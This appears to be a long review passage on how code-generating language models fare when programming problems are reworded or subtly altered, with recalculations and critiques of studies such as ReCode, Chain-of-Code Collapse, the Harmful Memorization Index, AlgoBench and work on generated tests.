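Codex's solve rate depended even more on where the description was placed in the prompt. The rate was 39.9% when the description was a docstring and 27.9% when the same text was a series of comments. With comments, Codex often wrote more comments instead of attempting the problem, and they made up 41% of its lines, compared with 11% with the docstring. Adding "Write code to solve the above problem" to the docstring reduced the solve rate to 28.4%. Starting the program with an empty function called `solve()` reduced it to 14.8%, partly because many programs defined the function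 but never called it. When Shirafuji and colleagues added the missing call, the rate rose to 26.1%.

These failures are little evidence of whether Codex understood the problems, because Codex continued whatever text it received, and more comments can plausibly follow a page of comments. OpenAI trained InstructGPT and ChatGPT to follow instructions, which may be why layout affected them much less.

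Shirafuji and colleagues also found that changing the variable names in a problem description lowered Codex's solve rate. On ten problems, replacing names such as `a` and `b` with long random identifiers reduced the rate from 54.9% to 34.0%. Replacing them with neutral letters in alphabetical order reduced it from 54.6% to 42.0%. Swapping the existing names, so that H might stand for the width and W for the height, reduced it from 52.0% to 32.8% on nine problems. All of these edits preserve the meaning, but the swapped names would also confuse many human programmers. The experiment covered only Codex, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT still had this weakness.

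### Other programming languages

All the results so far concern Python, except those from the Copilot study. Rabbi and colleagues adapted 29 edits from ReCode to Java, C++ and JavaScript and tested six open models with one to seven billion parameters. Four were versions of InCoder and CodeGen, and two were the newer Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder.

Rabbi and colleagues also used much stricter reference tests, averaging 710 to 748 per problem depending on the language, compared with fewer than eight in the original HumanEval. These tests exposed mistakes in the benchmark's reference solutions, and the researchers had to correct between 30 and 50 solutions in each language. A weak set of tests can hide a loss of robustness, because a program that has become subtly wrong after the edit may still pass.

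Every model's score fell in all three languages, by an amount that depended on the language and the kind of edit. A model's robustness score in Python is therefore a poor predictor of its robustness in Java. Larger models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones, and in several cases they were less robust. Semantic edits were at least as disruptive as syntactic ones, whereas in Wang and colleagues' Python experiments syntactic edits were clearly the most disruptive. These are again worst-case scores, so they don't show how often an average user would notice the difference.

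In one example, CodeGen-6B-Multi wrote a correct program for `greatestCommonDivisor`, but failed when a one-letter typo changed the name to `grewtestCommonDivisor`. The new program repeatedly subtracts one number from the other and then returns the second number unchanged. For 25 and 15 it returns 15, although the prompt gives the correct answer, 5, and still asks for the greatest common divisor in plain English.

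### Stories, games and borrowed vocabulary

More extensive rewordings change the setting of a problem. For *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model rewrite 100 LeetCode problems from LiveCodeBench. Some versions were stories or games, and others used vocabulary from another field, so an "array of integers" could become "daily revenue". Other versions changed the examples or added constraints that were supposed to be irrelevant. Nine models attempted the rewritten problems, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are much stronger than any model in the earlier experiments.

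The main results include both losses and gains in pass rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 90% of the original problems but only 35.7% of those with borrowed vocabulary, a loss of 54.3 points. (The largest loss given in the abstract is 42.1 points, which is Claude's result with added constraints.) Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 95% and never lost more than 5.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B apparently gained 35.3 points when the examples changed, and turning problems into stories seemed to help eight of the nine models.

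Most of these gains are doubtful. With one program for each of 100 problems, every pass rate must be a whole percentage, but the totals include values such as 97.37%. The totals also disagree with the paper's separate results for easy, medium and hard problems. The models' scores on the original wording fit a set of 33 easy, 50 medium and 17 hard problems, and the table uses those counts to recalculate the totals for the story versions.

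| Model | Original | Story, reported total | Story, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 97.4% | 94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% | 63.4% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-14B | 88% | 91.2% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83% | 90.4% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 71% | 83.0% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59% | 79.7% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 54% | 70.5% | 48% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 57.7% | 34% |
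| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 44.7% | 22% |

In the recalculated figures, stories help only two models, by two and three points, and the average pass rate falls from 67% to 59%. Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it falls from 64% to 61%. Llama's gain from changed examples shrinks from 35 points to 12. The reported totals may differ because they count individual tests, so a program that passes nine tests out of ten earns 90% instead of nothing. Comparing such a figure with an ordinary pass rate would produce false gains. However, Roh and colleagues do not describe their totals this way, and the error may lie elsewhere.

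The recalculation makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's large loss even larger. The model solved all 33 easy problems in their original form but only 16 as stories. DeepSeek-7B, a much weaker model, solved 32 of the same 33 as stories, so the stories themselves were not the obstacle.

Roh and colleagues looked at some of Claude's failures. In one problem, which required a condition to hold for every window of consecutive elements, Claude restated the rule correctly in the reworded problem's terms but wrote code that checked the elements one at a time. In another, it read a passenger's age from the wrong two characters of a string. They also noticed that Claude's code for the reworded problems lacked its usual explanatory comments. They suggest that writing comments may help a model stay on track, but this evidence is only a correlation.

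Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass rate fell 49 points when the problems were reworded as stories, while another strong model's fell one point. The paper describes some of Claude's programs as drastically incomplete. Claude may be sensitive to the rewording, but a fault in how the experiment collected the answers could produce the same result. Running the original problems again alongside the reworded ones would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Until someone repeats the experiment, the result is a reason to investigate Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not much evidence about strong models in general.

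Adding constraints may also change the problem itself. Roh and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate how well each kind of edit preserved the problem's logic, on a scale from 1 to 10. Stories scored 8.9 and added constraints only 3.8. One added constraint was that the input is a palindrome. A model might reasonably rely on this to write a simpler program, which would then fail the reference tests because their inputs are not palindromes. On the recalculated figures, the average pass rate with added constraints was 47%, 12 points lower than with stories. Some of that difference may come from models following the new constraints.

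Roh and colleagues suggest that extra constraints can also help by making hidden assumptions explicit. They cite 11 problems that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only when the constraints were present. But they also report that Gemini failed only five of the original problems, which is inconsistent with that count.

### Descriptions that contradict themselves

Edits that damage the information in a description lower the pass rate much more. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) studied ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory descriptions, and GPT-4's pass rate fell from 73.8% to 6.7% on the contradictory ones.

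Like the word-counting task whose description and example disagreed, this task no longer has a single right answer, so this is not a failure of robustness to rewording.

A score of 6.7% therefore shows how rarely GPT-4's interpretation agreed with the tests. Suppose every task ended with an added sentence that contradicted the earlier text, while the tests stayed the same. A model that always followed the last sentence would fail every task, and one that always followed the earlier text would score as if nothing had changed, but neither would be more robust than the other. A high score could even be a bad sign, because the model might have recognised a familiar benchmark problem and ignored the rest of the text.

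For contradictory descriptions, counting how often a model points out the conflict would be more informative than an ordinary pass rate. For ambiguous ones, researchers could count any program that fits a reasonable reading as correct, which an ordinary pass rate does not do.

### Security flaws that the tests miss

Rewording can also do harm that the pass rate doesn't reflect. Reference tests usually check what a function returns, and a program can return all the right values and still be open to attack. According to Roh and colleagues, the DeceptPrompt study by Wu and colleagues (2023) found that harmless-looking changes to a description can make a model write insecure code. DeceptPrompt is an attack designed to produce this result, so it shows that such wordings exist. Neither it nor the pass rates above show how often a user would write one by accident.

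### Why the reported losses differ so much

Much of the difference comes from how each study combines its results. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, CodeGen-16B-mono had a Robust Drop of 58% when it had to solve all 50 edited descriptions of a problem. If each edited description independently had a 1.7% chance of making the model fail on a problem it had originally solved, its chance of solving all 50 would be 0.983⁵⁰, or 42%. An average loss of less than 2% could therefore produce the worst-case loss of 58%.

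In practice, failures probably cluster on certain problems, which would make the average loss higher for the same worst-case score. But the calculation shows that the 58% in this study and the 2% to 3% that Chen and colleagues measured with NLPerturbator don't have to conflict. The Copilot results show a similar gap between average and worst-case loss on a smaller scale. The average pass rate rose slightly with the paraphrase, but only 98 of the 112 original successes still passed, a worst-case loss of 12.5% from one rewording.

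Low original pass rates also inflate relative losses. In the NLPerturbator experiment on HumanEval, InCoder had the largest relative loss (5.6%) and WizardCoder one of the smallest (1.8%), but their pass rates fell by nearly the same amount, 0.9 and 0.8 percentage points.

The effect also depends on the kind of edit, but the usual names for edits are too imprecise for comparing studies. "Synonym substitution" included replacing "calculate" with "compute" in one experiment and, before human review, "odd" with "queer" in another. Careful synonyms and paraphrases had almost no effect on average. Pass rates fell more on average when edits changed the layout for a model that only continues text, removed helpful variable names, or turned the programming task into a story that the reader had to translate back. Some of these edits also make the task harder for people.

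It is less clear whether a more detailed description protects a model. A typo in one sentence does less damage if an example repeats the same information, but more detail also creates more places for something to go wrong. HumanEval descriptions average 47 words and MBPP descriptions 18. Chen and colleagues found a slightly larger relative loss on HumanEval, which they attribute to its more complicated text, while Wang and colleagues found larger losses on MBPP, which they attribute to its more varied code style. The two collections differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of detail. A better test would apply the same edits to the same problems with and without the examples.

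Newer models generally seem less sensitive to rewording, but the evidence is thin. The gap between the best and worst layouts shrank from 9 points for Codex to 1.5 for ChatGPT, though ChatGPT already solves about 90% of the problems, so its pass rate has less room to vary. Rewriting problems as stories hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate but apparently made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's collapse. Both models date from early 2025 and are the newest in any of these experiments. No function-level rewording results appear to exist yet for models released since mid-2026.

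## Does a model notice when a familiar problem asks for something else?

A model might still write correct code after a task is reworded because it follows each description closely, or because it recognises a familiar exercise and writes the usual solution. Rewording experiments can't show which explanation is right, since the usual solution is correct either way. Other experiments change what the task requires, so that the usual solution fails the tests.

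If "at least n letters" becomes "more than n letters", for example, a model that still writes `>=` has solved the old task. A model can also attempt the new task and make another mistake, such as returning the words instead of counting them. Both lower the pass rate equally, so researchers also have to look at what the wrong programs do to tell the two failures apart.

### Early results with Codex

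In *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, Karmakar, D'Ambros and colleagues (2022) gave Codex 115 Python exercises from the programming site HackerRank, and it solved 111 without seeing any worked examples. They then wrote variants with a different goal for 20 exercises that were easy to change this way, and Codex solved only 3. One exercise asked for the sum of the elements in a set. When the researchers asked for the product instead, Codex still printed the sum.

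Karmakar and colleagues took this as a sign of memorisation, along with Codex's ability to solve some exercises that were missing essential information. They report that Codex often gave the original solution, but not how many of the 17 failures involved this. They also didn't test harmless rewordings of the same 20 exercises, so we don't know how many Codex would have failed after rewording alone.

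Their other results are more mixed. They wrote templates with interchangeable parts, which produced up to 250 variants of a single problem. One template was based on Fizz Buzz, a standard interview exercise about numbers divisible by three and five. Despite the exercise's familiarity, Codex handled almost all other pairs of divisors, though it sometimes read "twenty-three" as 2 minus 3. In another template, it correctly wrote the logical operation XOR but failed on NAND and XNOR. Those operations are less common, so the failures don't show that Codex was repeating the XOR solution.

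In *DS-1000*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) compared harmless edits, such as paraphrasing a question, with altering edits, such as asking for the minimum instead of the maximum. They collected data-science questions from Stack Overflow and edited some by hand. They also edited 20 exercises from numpy-100, a set of practice problems that people had copied several thousand times on GitHub. The table gives Codex's pass rates.

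| Problems | Edit | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Meaning preserved | 53.2% | 49.8% |
| Stack Overflow | Meaning altered | 47.2% | 38.2% |
| numpy-100 | Meaning preserved | 72.5% | 50.8% |
| numpy-100 | Meaning altered | 72.5% | 23.6% |

(The two original rates for Stack Overflow differ because each kind of edit applied to different questions.)

On the Stack Overflow questions, Codex lost 3.4 points after harmless edits and 9.0 after edits that altered the task. Its losses on numpy-100 were much larger, which Lai and colleagues attribute to how often those solutions appear online. But harmless edits alone lowered its score there by 21.7 points, so unfamiliar wording or layout may explain much of the 48.9-point loss after task-altering edits.

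After the altering edits to numpy-100, Codex gave the original answer in 36% of cases. Since it failed about 76% of the time, nearly half of its failures were original answers. But an ordinary coding mistake can also produce the original answer. For example, one exercise asks for the position of the 100th element of an array. Python counts from zero, so the solution contains 99. The altered version asks for the 99th element, so its solution contains 98. A program that still uses 99 matches the original solution, but a programmer who forgot that Python counts from zero would write the same program.

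Shirafuji and colleagues examined the wrong programs by hand. They inverted three beginners' problems and had Codex write 20 programs for each.

| Original problem | Inverted problem | Solved originally | Solved after inversion | Right approach after inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the values in ascending order? | Descending order? | 71% | 40% | 80% |
| Sort the values in ascending order | Descending order | 54% | 35% | 95% |
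| Is the circle inside the rectangle? | Is the rectangle inside the circle? | 22% | 0% | 40% |

(The paper's discussion assigns the fall from 71% to 40% to the sorting problem, but its table gives it for the order check.)

For the order check, 8 of the 20 programs were correct and only 3 (15%) solved the original problem. Most of the others took the right approach but made small mistakes, such as printing extra text or leaving out a line break. The pass rate fell by 31 points, so a reader who saw only that figure could easily overestimate how often Codex ignored the change.

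### Changing one element of the solution

The early studies altered a few dozen to a few hundred problems by hand. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, automated the process and applied it to 1,518 tasks. Of these, 378 came from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, and 1,140 from BigCodeBench, whose harder tasks make more use of software libraries. They call their method code rewriting. It changes the solution first and the description afterwards:

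1. GPT-5 changes one core element of the logic in the reference solution. It must keep the same inputs and may not add any if-statements.
2. GPT-5 edits the description to match the new solution, keeping as much of the original wording as possible. If the function's old name would now be misleading, it also changes the name.
3. GPT-5 then acts as a judge and checks that the description matches the solution and that the new task is about as difficult as the old one.
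4. Zhang and colleagues run the new solution against new tests.
5. Four experienced Python programmers review every pair of tasks without seeing any model's results. If most of them reject a pair, or there is no majority, it goes back to the first step.

In one of the resulting pairs, the original task is to convert a number to binary, and the altered task also reverses the digits, so that 8 gives 0001 instead of 1000. In another, the formula changes from the nth decagonal number to the nth dodecagonal number. In a third, the task changes from finding the k largest numbers in a random list to finding the k smallest. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model specialised in code, solved all three originals and failed all three altered versions.

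The programmers accepted 97.6% of the MBPP+ pairs and 94.9% of the BigCodeBench pairs at the first review. The execution check is weaker than it seems for MBPP+, because Zhang and colleagues kept the old test inputs and ran the new solution to get the expected results. A solution will pass tests made from its own output unless it crashes or behaves randomly, so only GPT-5 and the programmers can catch a slight mismatch between the new description and the solution.

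### The Harmful Memorization Index

Zhang and colleagues call it "harmful memorisation" when a model solves the original task but fails the altered one with code that closely resembles the original solution. They state that this doesn't show whether the task was in the model's training data.

To measure it, they first compare the model's program for each altered task with the original reference solution in two ways. One compares the programs' abstract syntax trees, which represent the structure of code. The other counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one program's text into the other's. Both give a score between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical), and the similarity S for a task is their average. Sim is the average of S over all the altered tasks.

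The second ingredient, the relative accuracy drop (RAD), is the same as Relative Degradation, except that a gain on the altered tasks counts as zero:

$$\text{RAD} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}}\right)$$

The Harmful Memorization Index (HMI) is the product of the two:

$$\text{HMI} = \text{Sim} \times \text{RAD}$$

Suppose a model's programs have an average similarity of 0.6 to the original solutions and its pass rate falls from 80% to 60%. The relative drop is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25, so the index is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

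Multiplying the drop by the similarity keeps the index low unless both are high. With the same drop but a similarity of only 0.1, the index would be 0.025, because the model fails but writes code quite unlike the old solution. With a similarity of 0.9 and no drop, the index would be zero, because the model reuses the old code but adapts it correctly.

However, the index multiplies two averages, so it doesn't show whether the similar programs are the ones that fail. For example, two models could each attempt 100 tasks, solve 80 in their original form, and solve 60 of those 80 after alteration.

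| | Similarity of correct programs | Similarity of wrong programs | HMI | Instance-level HMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

Model A's failures look like old answers and Model B's don't, but the index is the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate an instance-level version, which uses only the tasks that the model solved in their original form:

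$$\text{iHMI} = \frac{1}{|T_{\text{passed}}|}\sum_{k \in T_{\text{passed}}} S_k \cdot \text{Drop}_k$$

Drop is 1 if the model fails the altered version of task k and 0 if it solves it. Each hypothetical model fails the altered versions of 20 of the 80 tasks it had solved, so Model A scores 20 × 0.9/80 = 0.225 and Model B scores 20 × 0.3/80 = 0.075.

The instance-level version is open to the selection effect because it keeps only tasks the model has solved. A model with an 80% chance of solving every task and a similarity of 0.3 would score 0.06 even if nobody changed the tasks.

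A low original pass rate inflates relative drops and makes the index unreliable, so Zhang and colleagues calculate it only when a model solves at least 10% of the original tasks and at least 50 of them. A weak model can also have a low index because its failed programs look nothing like a solution, so a low index isn't necessarily a good sign.

### Results by model size and type of edit

Each pair of percentages gives a general-purpose Qwen-2.5 model's pass rates on the original and altered tasks. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

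| Size | MBPP+ | HMI | BigCodeBench | HMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.2% → 29.4% | 0.072 | 9.5% → 3.2% | not calculated |
| 1.5 | 57.7% → 45.5% | 0.060 | 22.8% → 9.6% | 0.144 |
| 3 | 62.4% → 56.1% | 0.019 | 31.3% → 16.5% | 0.140 |
| 7 | 68.5% → 62.7% | 0.024 | 38.0% → 19.6% | 0.130 |
| 14 | 70.4% → 67.5% | 0.011 | 38.9% → 24.6% | 0.084 |
| 32 | 75.1% → 77.2% | 0.000 | 44.0% → 27.0% | 0.114 |

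On MBPP+, the index falls to zero for the largest model because that model solved slightly more altered tasks than original ones. On BigCodeBench, the largest model still lost more than a third of its original pass rate.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the index doesn't change steadily with model size. Dividing the index by the relative drop gives the average similarity, which explains most of the irregularity. On MBPP+, the relative drop shrinks at every step from the smallest model to the largest, but the index still rises between the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters because similarity rises from 0.18 to 0.28. On BigCodeBench, the relative drop barely changes between the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters (37% and 39%). The index rises by about a third, mainly because the larger model's programs, including the correct ones, look more like the reference solutions, which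 raises similarity from 0.23 to 0.30.

Four models from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 families show the same contrast between benchmarks, with a relative drop of at most 3% on MBPP+ but between 37% and 44% on BigCodeBench. However, the index for the Qwen-2.5 models specialised in code didn't reach zero on MBPP+. It fell from 0.062 at the smallest size to 0.033 at 3 billion parameters and was still 0.035 at 32 billion.

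The kind of edit also made a difference. These are the pass rates of the general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters.

| Edit | Example | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component swap | Maximum instead of sum | 75.0% → 71.2% | 38.2% → 26.7% |
| Constraint change | Loop takes every second item | 64.0% → 48.8% | 40.5% → 27.0% |
| Data transformation | Take logarithms first | 70.7% → 65.5% | 39.7% → 21.8% |
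| Logic reversal | Minimum instead of maximum | 72.1% → 80.9% | 44.0% → 28.0% |

On MBPP+, this model did better after reversals, a kind of edit that Codex had handled poorly. Changed constraints caused the largest loss, as they did for most of the other Qwen models. On BigCodeBench, all four kinds of edit caused substantial losses.

Some of these groups are small. BigCodeBench has only 50 logic reversals, and the smallest code-specialised model solved 4 of the originals and 3 of the altered versions, so a difference of one task counts as a 25% relative drop. The rule that excludes results with low original pass rates doesn't remove cases like this, because it applies to each benchmark as a whole.

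### Are the altered tasks simply harder?

If the altered tasks were harder, the pass rate would fall even for a model that noticed every change. The four programmers judged the two tasks similar in difficulty in 91% of the MBPP+ pairs, and the altered task harder in 4% and easier in 5%. For BigCodeBench, the figures were 79%, 11% and 10%.

The tasks that became harder are too few to explain the BigCodeBench losses. The largest Qwen model's pass rate fell by 17 points, but only 11% of the tasks became harder. If the model had originally solved 44% of those, its average rate, failing all of them would lower its pass rate by about 5 points. Even if it had originally solved them all, the drop would be 11 points, and the tasks that became easier should have offset some of that.

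But two tasks can be equally difficult for a programmer and not for a model. A programmer who can look up the formulas will find decagonal and dodecagonal numbers equally easy. A model without access to a reference has to recall or derive each formula, and may get only one right. It could then fail without having overlooked the word "dodecagonal". Data transformations also add a step to the program, and the model can get that step wrong.

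Unfamiliar phrasing is a less likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 reword the original tasks without changing their meaning. On MBPP+, all six general-purpose Qwen models did slightly better on the reworded tasks, but the altered tasks caused an average relative drop of 12%. On BigCodeBench, the average relative drops were 5% for rewording and 46% for alteration.

This control doesn't account for a difference in the tests. The reworded tasks kept their original tests, while the altered BigCodeBench tasks needed new ones. If some new tests depend on details missing from the description, they will reject reasonable programs. The existing checks could miss this, because the new reference solution passes the tests anyway and the programmers rated only the descriptions, solutions and difficulty. To measure the problem, a few programmers could solve a sample of altered tasks from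 the descriptions alone, and the researchers could count how many of their solutions the tests reject.

### How similar is too similar?

A correct solution to the altered problem often resembles the old one. The correct program for "more than n letters" differs from the old program by one character, so its similarity score is close to 1. Code rewriting changes only one element of each solution, so a model that adapts perfectly can score as high on similarity as one that repeats the old answer. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues combine similarity with the drop in pass rate.

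The scores are also low. On BigCodeBench, the average similarity was 0.27 for the general-purpose Qwen models and 0.32 for those specialised in code. The Llama models scored between 0.14 and 0.27 across both benchmarks. These averages don't show that the typical failure closely copies the original, though the models may have written the old solution in a different style, which would lower the score.

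Replacing the similarity formula with several alternatives left the trends between models much the same. This makes the comparison of models more credible, but none of the alternatives measures whether a program solves the original problem.

A more direct check would be to run each failed program on the tests for the original task. A program that passes them has solved the original task, whatever its code looks like. This check would be easy to run on MBPP+, where the original and altered tasks share test inputs. Zhang and colleagues show that small changes to BigCodeBench tasks cause many new failures, but without this check, we can't tell how many of the failed programs solve the original task.

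### Newer models

*AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are more recent than the Qwen-2.5 models (2024) and the Llama 4 models (early 2025). The study turned 300 contest problems into 598 variants and accepted a variant only if the original solution failed on it.

One kind of edit makes fixed data changeable. Suppose a program must repeatedly find the sum of different stretches of numbers in a list. If the list never changes, the program can calculate running totals once and find each sum with a single subtraction. If the altered problem also allows updates to the list, the running totals become outdated, and the program needs a more elaborate data structure to stay fast.

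Five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, solved an average of 85.1% of the source problems but only 53.6% of the variants, a drop of 31.5 percentage points. The newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which attempted 52 problems each, had an average drop of 33.3%. Song and colleagues define the drop as the difference between two pass rates, so this figure is presumably also in percentage points, which would make the older and newer models' drops about the same size.

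These results are compatible with the drop disappearing on MBPP+. Song and colleagues deliberately require a different algorithm or running time, so a variant can be harder than its source. Even a person who noticed the change immediately might not know how to build the necessary data structure. A fair comparison would also test the models on unrelated problems that need the same advanced algorithms. If the models did equally badly on those, resemblance to a familiar problem would not be the cause.

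AlgoBench addresses this question more directly with TrapRate, the share of wrong programs that reuse the structure of the original algorithm. Song and colleagues found that reusing the old solution and choosing an algorithm that was too slow were much more common errors than ordinary programming mistakes. GPT-4o's TrapRate increased when they added the source problem to its prompt, which suggests that seeing a similar problem can lead a model to reuse the old method. But some variants only make the input larger, so the original algorithm is still correct but takes too long. Reusing it in those cases shows that the model misjudged the running time, not that it solved the wrong problem.

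Some old answers also passed the tests. In one variant, the program has to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The models' programs took the items with the highest ratio of value to weight first. That method can give a wrong answer, and the variant was supposed to expose that error, but the programs' pass rate on the functional tests was 100% in the sampled runs.

Unedited benchmark problems can cause the same kind of mistake. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) examined tasks that models consistently failed and found that the models had mistaken some of them for a more familiar type. In one task about nested brackets, they wrote code for the standard exercise of checking whether brackets are balanced and overlooked details in the description.

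There appear to be no published results yet on how models released since mid-2026 handle small alterations that leave a problem's difficulty unchanged. The closest evidence about recent models comes from AlgoBench, but its results don't show whether a model failed because it missed the change or because the new problem was too hard.

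## Do generated tests hold up when the program they test is rewritten or altered?

When the program itself is the specification, generated tests should expect the same results after a harmless rewrite and new ones after an alteration.

In 2026, Haroon and colleagues studied how generated tests hold up on both rewritten and altered programs. The tests became less reliable after both kinds of edit, and nearly every test that failed on an altered program was correct for the original. It is less clear why this happened and whether such a test should count as a failure.

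### How the experiment worked

The eight models were GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models, GPT-OSS and Nemotron-3-Nano. Each model went through the same steps:

1. The model writes tests for Java and Python programs from CodeNet until it has 100 programs in each language on which all of its tests pass.
2. Haroon and colleagues edit each of these programs in 14 ways, one at a time.
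3. The model writes tests for the edited program in a fresh session, without the original program or the old tests.
4. The new tests run on the edited program.

Five of the edits change what the program does. The other nine do not; they include adding an empty loop or an unused parameter, giving variables misleading names, and removing all comments.

The paper gives the sample as 100 programs "per LLM", but it must be 100 per model in each language, because eight models, two languages, 100 programs and 14 edits make 22,400 variants, close to the 22,374 reported. Five altering edits to 1,600 programs should then give at most 8,000 altered variants, but a later analysis covers 8,585.

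### One program, two edits

One of the Python programs reads a number n, then n strings, and prints how many different strings it has seen. In simplified form, it does this:

```python
n = int(input())
seen = set()
for _ in range(n):
    seen.add(input())
print(len(seen))
```

The real program keeps a separate list for each string length from 1 to 10, which gives it many more branches. All seven of GPT-5.2's tests for it passed.

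Haroon and colleagues then changed `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)`, so that the program ignores the last string. When GPT-5.2 wrote tests for this version, 82% of them passed. One failing test enters ten different strings, from "a" to "jjjjjjjjjj", and expects the program to print 10. The altered program stops after nine and prints 9.

Line coverage fell from 100% to 68%, and branch coverage from 81% to 50%. In the failing test, for example, the only ten-letter string comes last, so the altered program never reaches the code for ten-letter strings, although the original program would have reached it with the same input. Lower coverage after an altering edit can therefore be another result of expecting the old behaviour, not a separate weakness.

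In another version, the researchers left `range(n)` alone and added an `else` block that does nothing. The pass rate was 80%, slightly lower than when they changed `range(n)`. In a suite of about ten tests, a single failure lowers the pass rate by about ten points, so results from one program aren't enough to tell which edit lowers it more.

### Results across all programs

| | Original | After preserving edits | After altering edits |
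|---|---|---|---|
| Test pass rate | 100% | 78.9% | 66.5% |
| Line coverage | 79.3% | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| Branch coverage | 76.1% | 69.2% | 60.6% |
| Tests per program | 13.2 | 12.1 | 13.9 |

GPT-5 Mini held up best, with pass rates of 90.9% after edits that preserved the program's behaviour and 82.9% after edits that changed it. Nemotron-3-Nano did worst, with 55.9% and 40.7%. GPT-5.2 had the highest line coverage on the original programs (85.6%), but its pass rate fell to 56.2% after behaviour-changing edits. Haroon and colleagues see this as a sign that the model had memorised the programs. Another explanation is that thorough tests are more likely to depend on the altered line, which gives the model more chances to get it wrong.

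Among the harmless edits, adding an unused parameter had an unusually large effect on the size of the test suites. The models then wrote only 8.1 tests per program, and line coverage fell to 65.7%. Haroon and colleagues suggest that the parameter distracts the model, but they don't test this explanation.

They also compared each new suite with the one for the original program, counting two tests as the same if they executed the same lines. After altering edits, a suite had on average 9.7 new tests and lacked 8.8 of the old ones, and the match rate was 29.3%. After preserving edits, the averages were 11.8 new tests and 10.9 missing ones, and the match rate was 18.1%.

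Haroon and colleagues conclude that models respond more to the size of an edit than to its meaning. But a model in a fresh session doesn't know the program was edited, so it could respond to the size of the edit only if it remembered the original. The study's method of matching tests offers a simpler explanation. An added loop, for instance, puts an extra line in the path of every test that reaches it. Unless the comparison ignores added lines, even an identical test would no longer match. Edits that preserve the program's behavior touch more lines than edits that change it, so they would produce fewer matches for this reason alone. The study also has no match rate for two suites written for the same unedited program.

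### Tests that fit the original program

Of 119,163 tests, 23,977 failed on the altered programs. To find out why, Haroon and colleagues reran the failing tests on the original programs, where 23,737 (99%) passed while executing the lines that the edit had changed. They call this pattern residual alignment. It accounted for between 98.6% and 100% of the failures for each of the five altering edits.

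Here is how a test can turn out when `count_words` changes from "at least n letters" (`>=`) to "more than n letters" (`>`).

| Test | On the original | On the altered version | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `count_words(["cat", "horse"], 3) == 2` | passes | fails | Residual alignment |
| `count_words(["cat", "horse"], 3) == 1` | fails | passes | The test follows the edit |
| `count_words(["horse"], 3) == 1` | passes | passes | The edit makes no difference |
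| `count_words(["horse"], 3) == 0` | fails | fails | An ordinary mistake |

The 99% figure means that nearly every test that failed on the altered program showed residual alignment, expecting the old behaviour, rather than an ordinary mistake. It doesn't measure how often the models missed the edit, because that also depends on how many of the 95,186 passing tests expected the new behaviour. Haroon and colleagues don't separate those from tests that pass on both versions. If 60,000 expected the new behaviour, the models accounted for the edit in most cases where it mattered, but if only 5,000 did, they usually missed it. Running the passing tests on the original programs would show how many did.

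These counts also don't match the average pass rate. If 23,977 of 119,163 tests failed, the failure rate is 20%, but an average pass rate of 66.5% implies a failure rate of 33.5%. Averaging the pass rates of individual suites could explain the difference. Suppose one suite has 20 tests that all pass and another has 2 that both fail. Then 91% of the tests pass, but the average of the two suites' pass rates is 50%. For this to raise the failure rate from 20% to 33.5%, the failures would have to be concentrated in small suites of about eight tests, compared with an overall average of 14. That is possible, especially if weaker models write fewer tests, but the paper doesn't give its averaging method.

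### How much of the fall could be luck?

Haroon and colleagues report no second run on the unchanged programs, so some of the later failures could come from the selection effect.

This effect could be large for some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to try 2,155 Python programs to produce 100 perfect suites, a success rate of less than 5%. If it had the same chance on every program, and each of the 13 tests in a suite passed or failed independently, each test would have a 79% chance of passing, since 0.79¹³ is about 0.05. If the model then wrote new tests for its 100 selected programs, the expected pass rate would be 79% even if the programs had not been edited. The same calculation gives 96% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which needed only 180 Java programs.

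The real effect is probably smaller, because the programs differ in difficulty. Also, 39% of the failed first attempts involved errors such as importing a testing tool that doesn't exist, which are weak evidence of how well the model understood the program. Still, by this calculation, a rerun on the original programs could by itself produce a fall as large as the one after harmless edits.

Luck is a much weaker explanation for the failures on altered programs. An ordinary mistake, one the model could also have made on the original program, would make its test fail on the original too. Only 240 of the 23,977 failing tests didn't fit the pattern of residual alignment, so ordinary mistakes can account for no more than about 1% of those failures.

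Comparing the two kinds of edit also reduces the role of luck, because both apply to the same selected programs. The average pass rate was 12 points lower after edits that changed a program's meaning than after edits that preserved it. The gap was 8 points for GPT-5 Mini and 15 for Nemotron-3-Nano. These gaps estimate the effect of changing the meaning better than the full 33-point fall does, although the two kinds of edit also differ in size.

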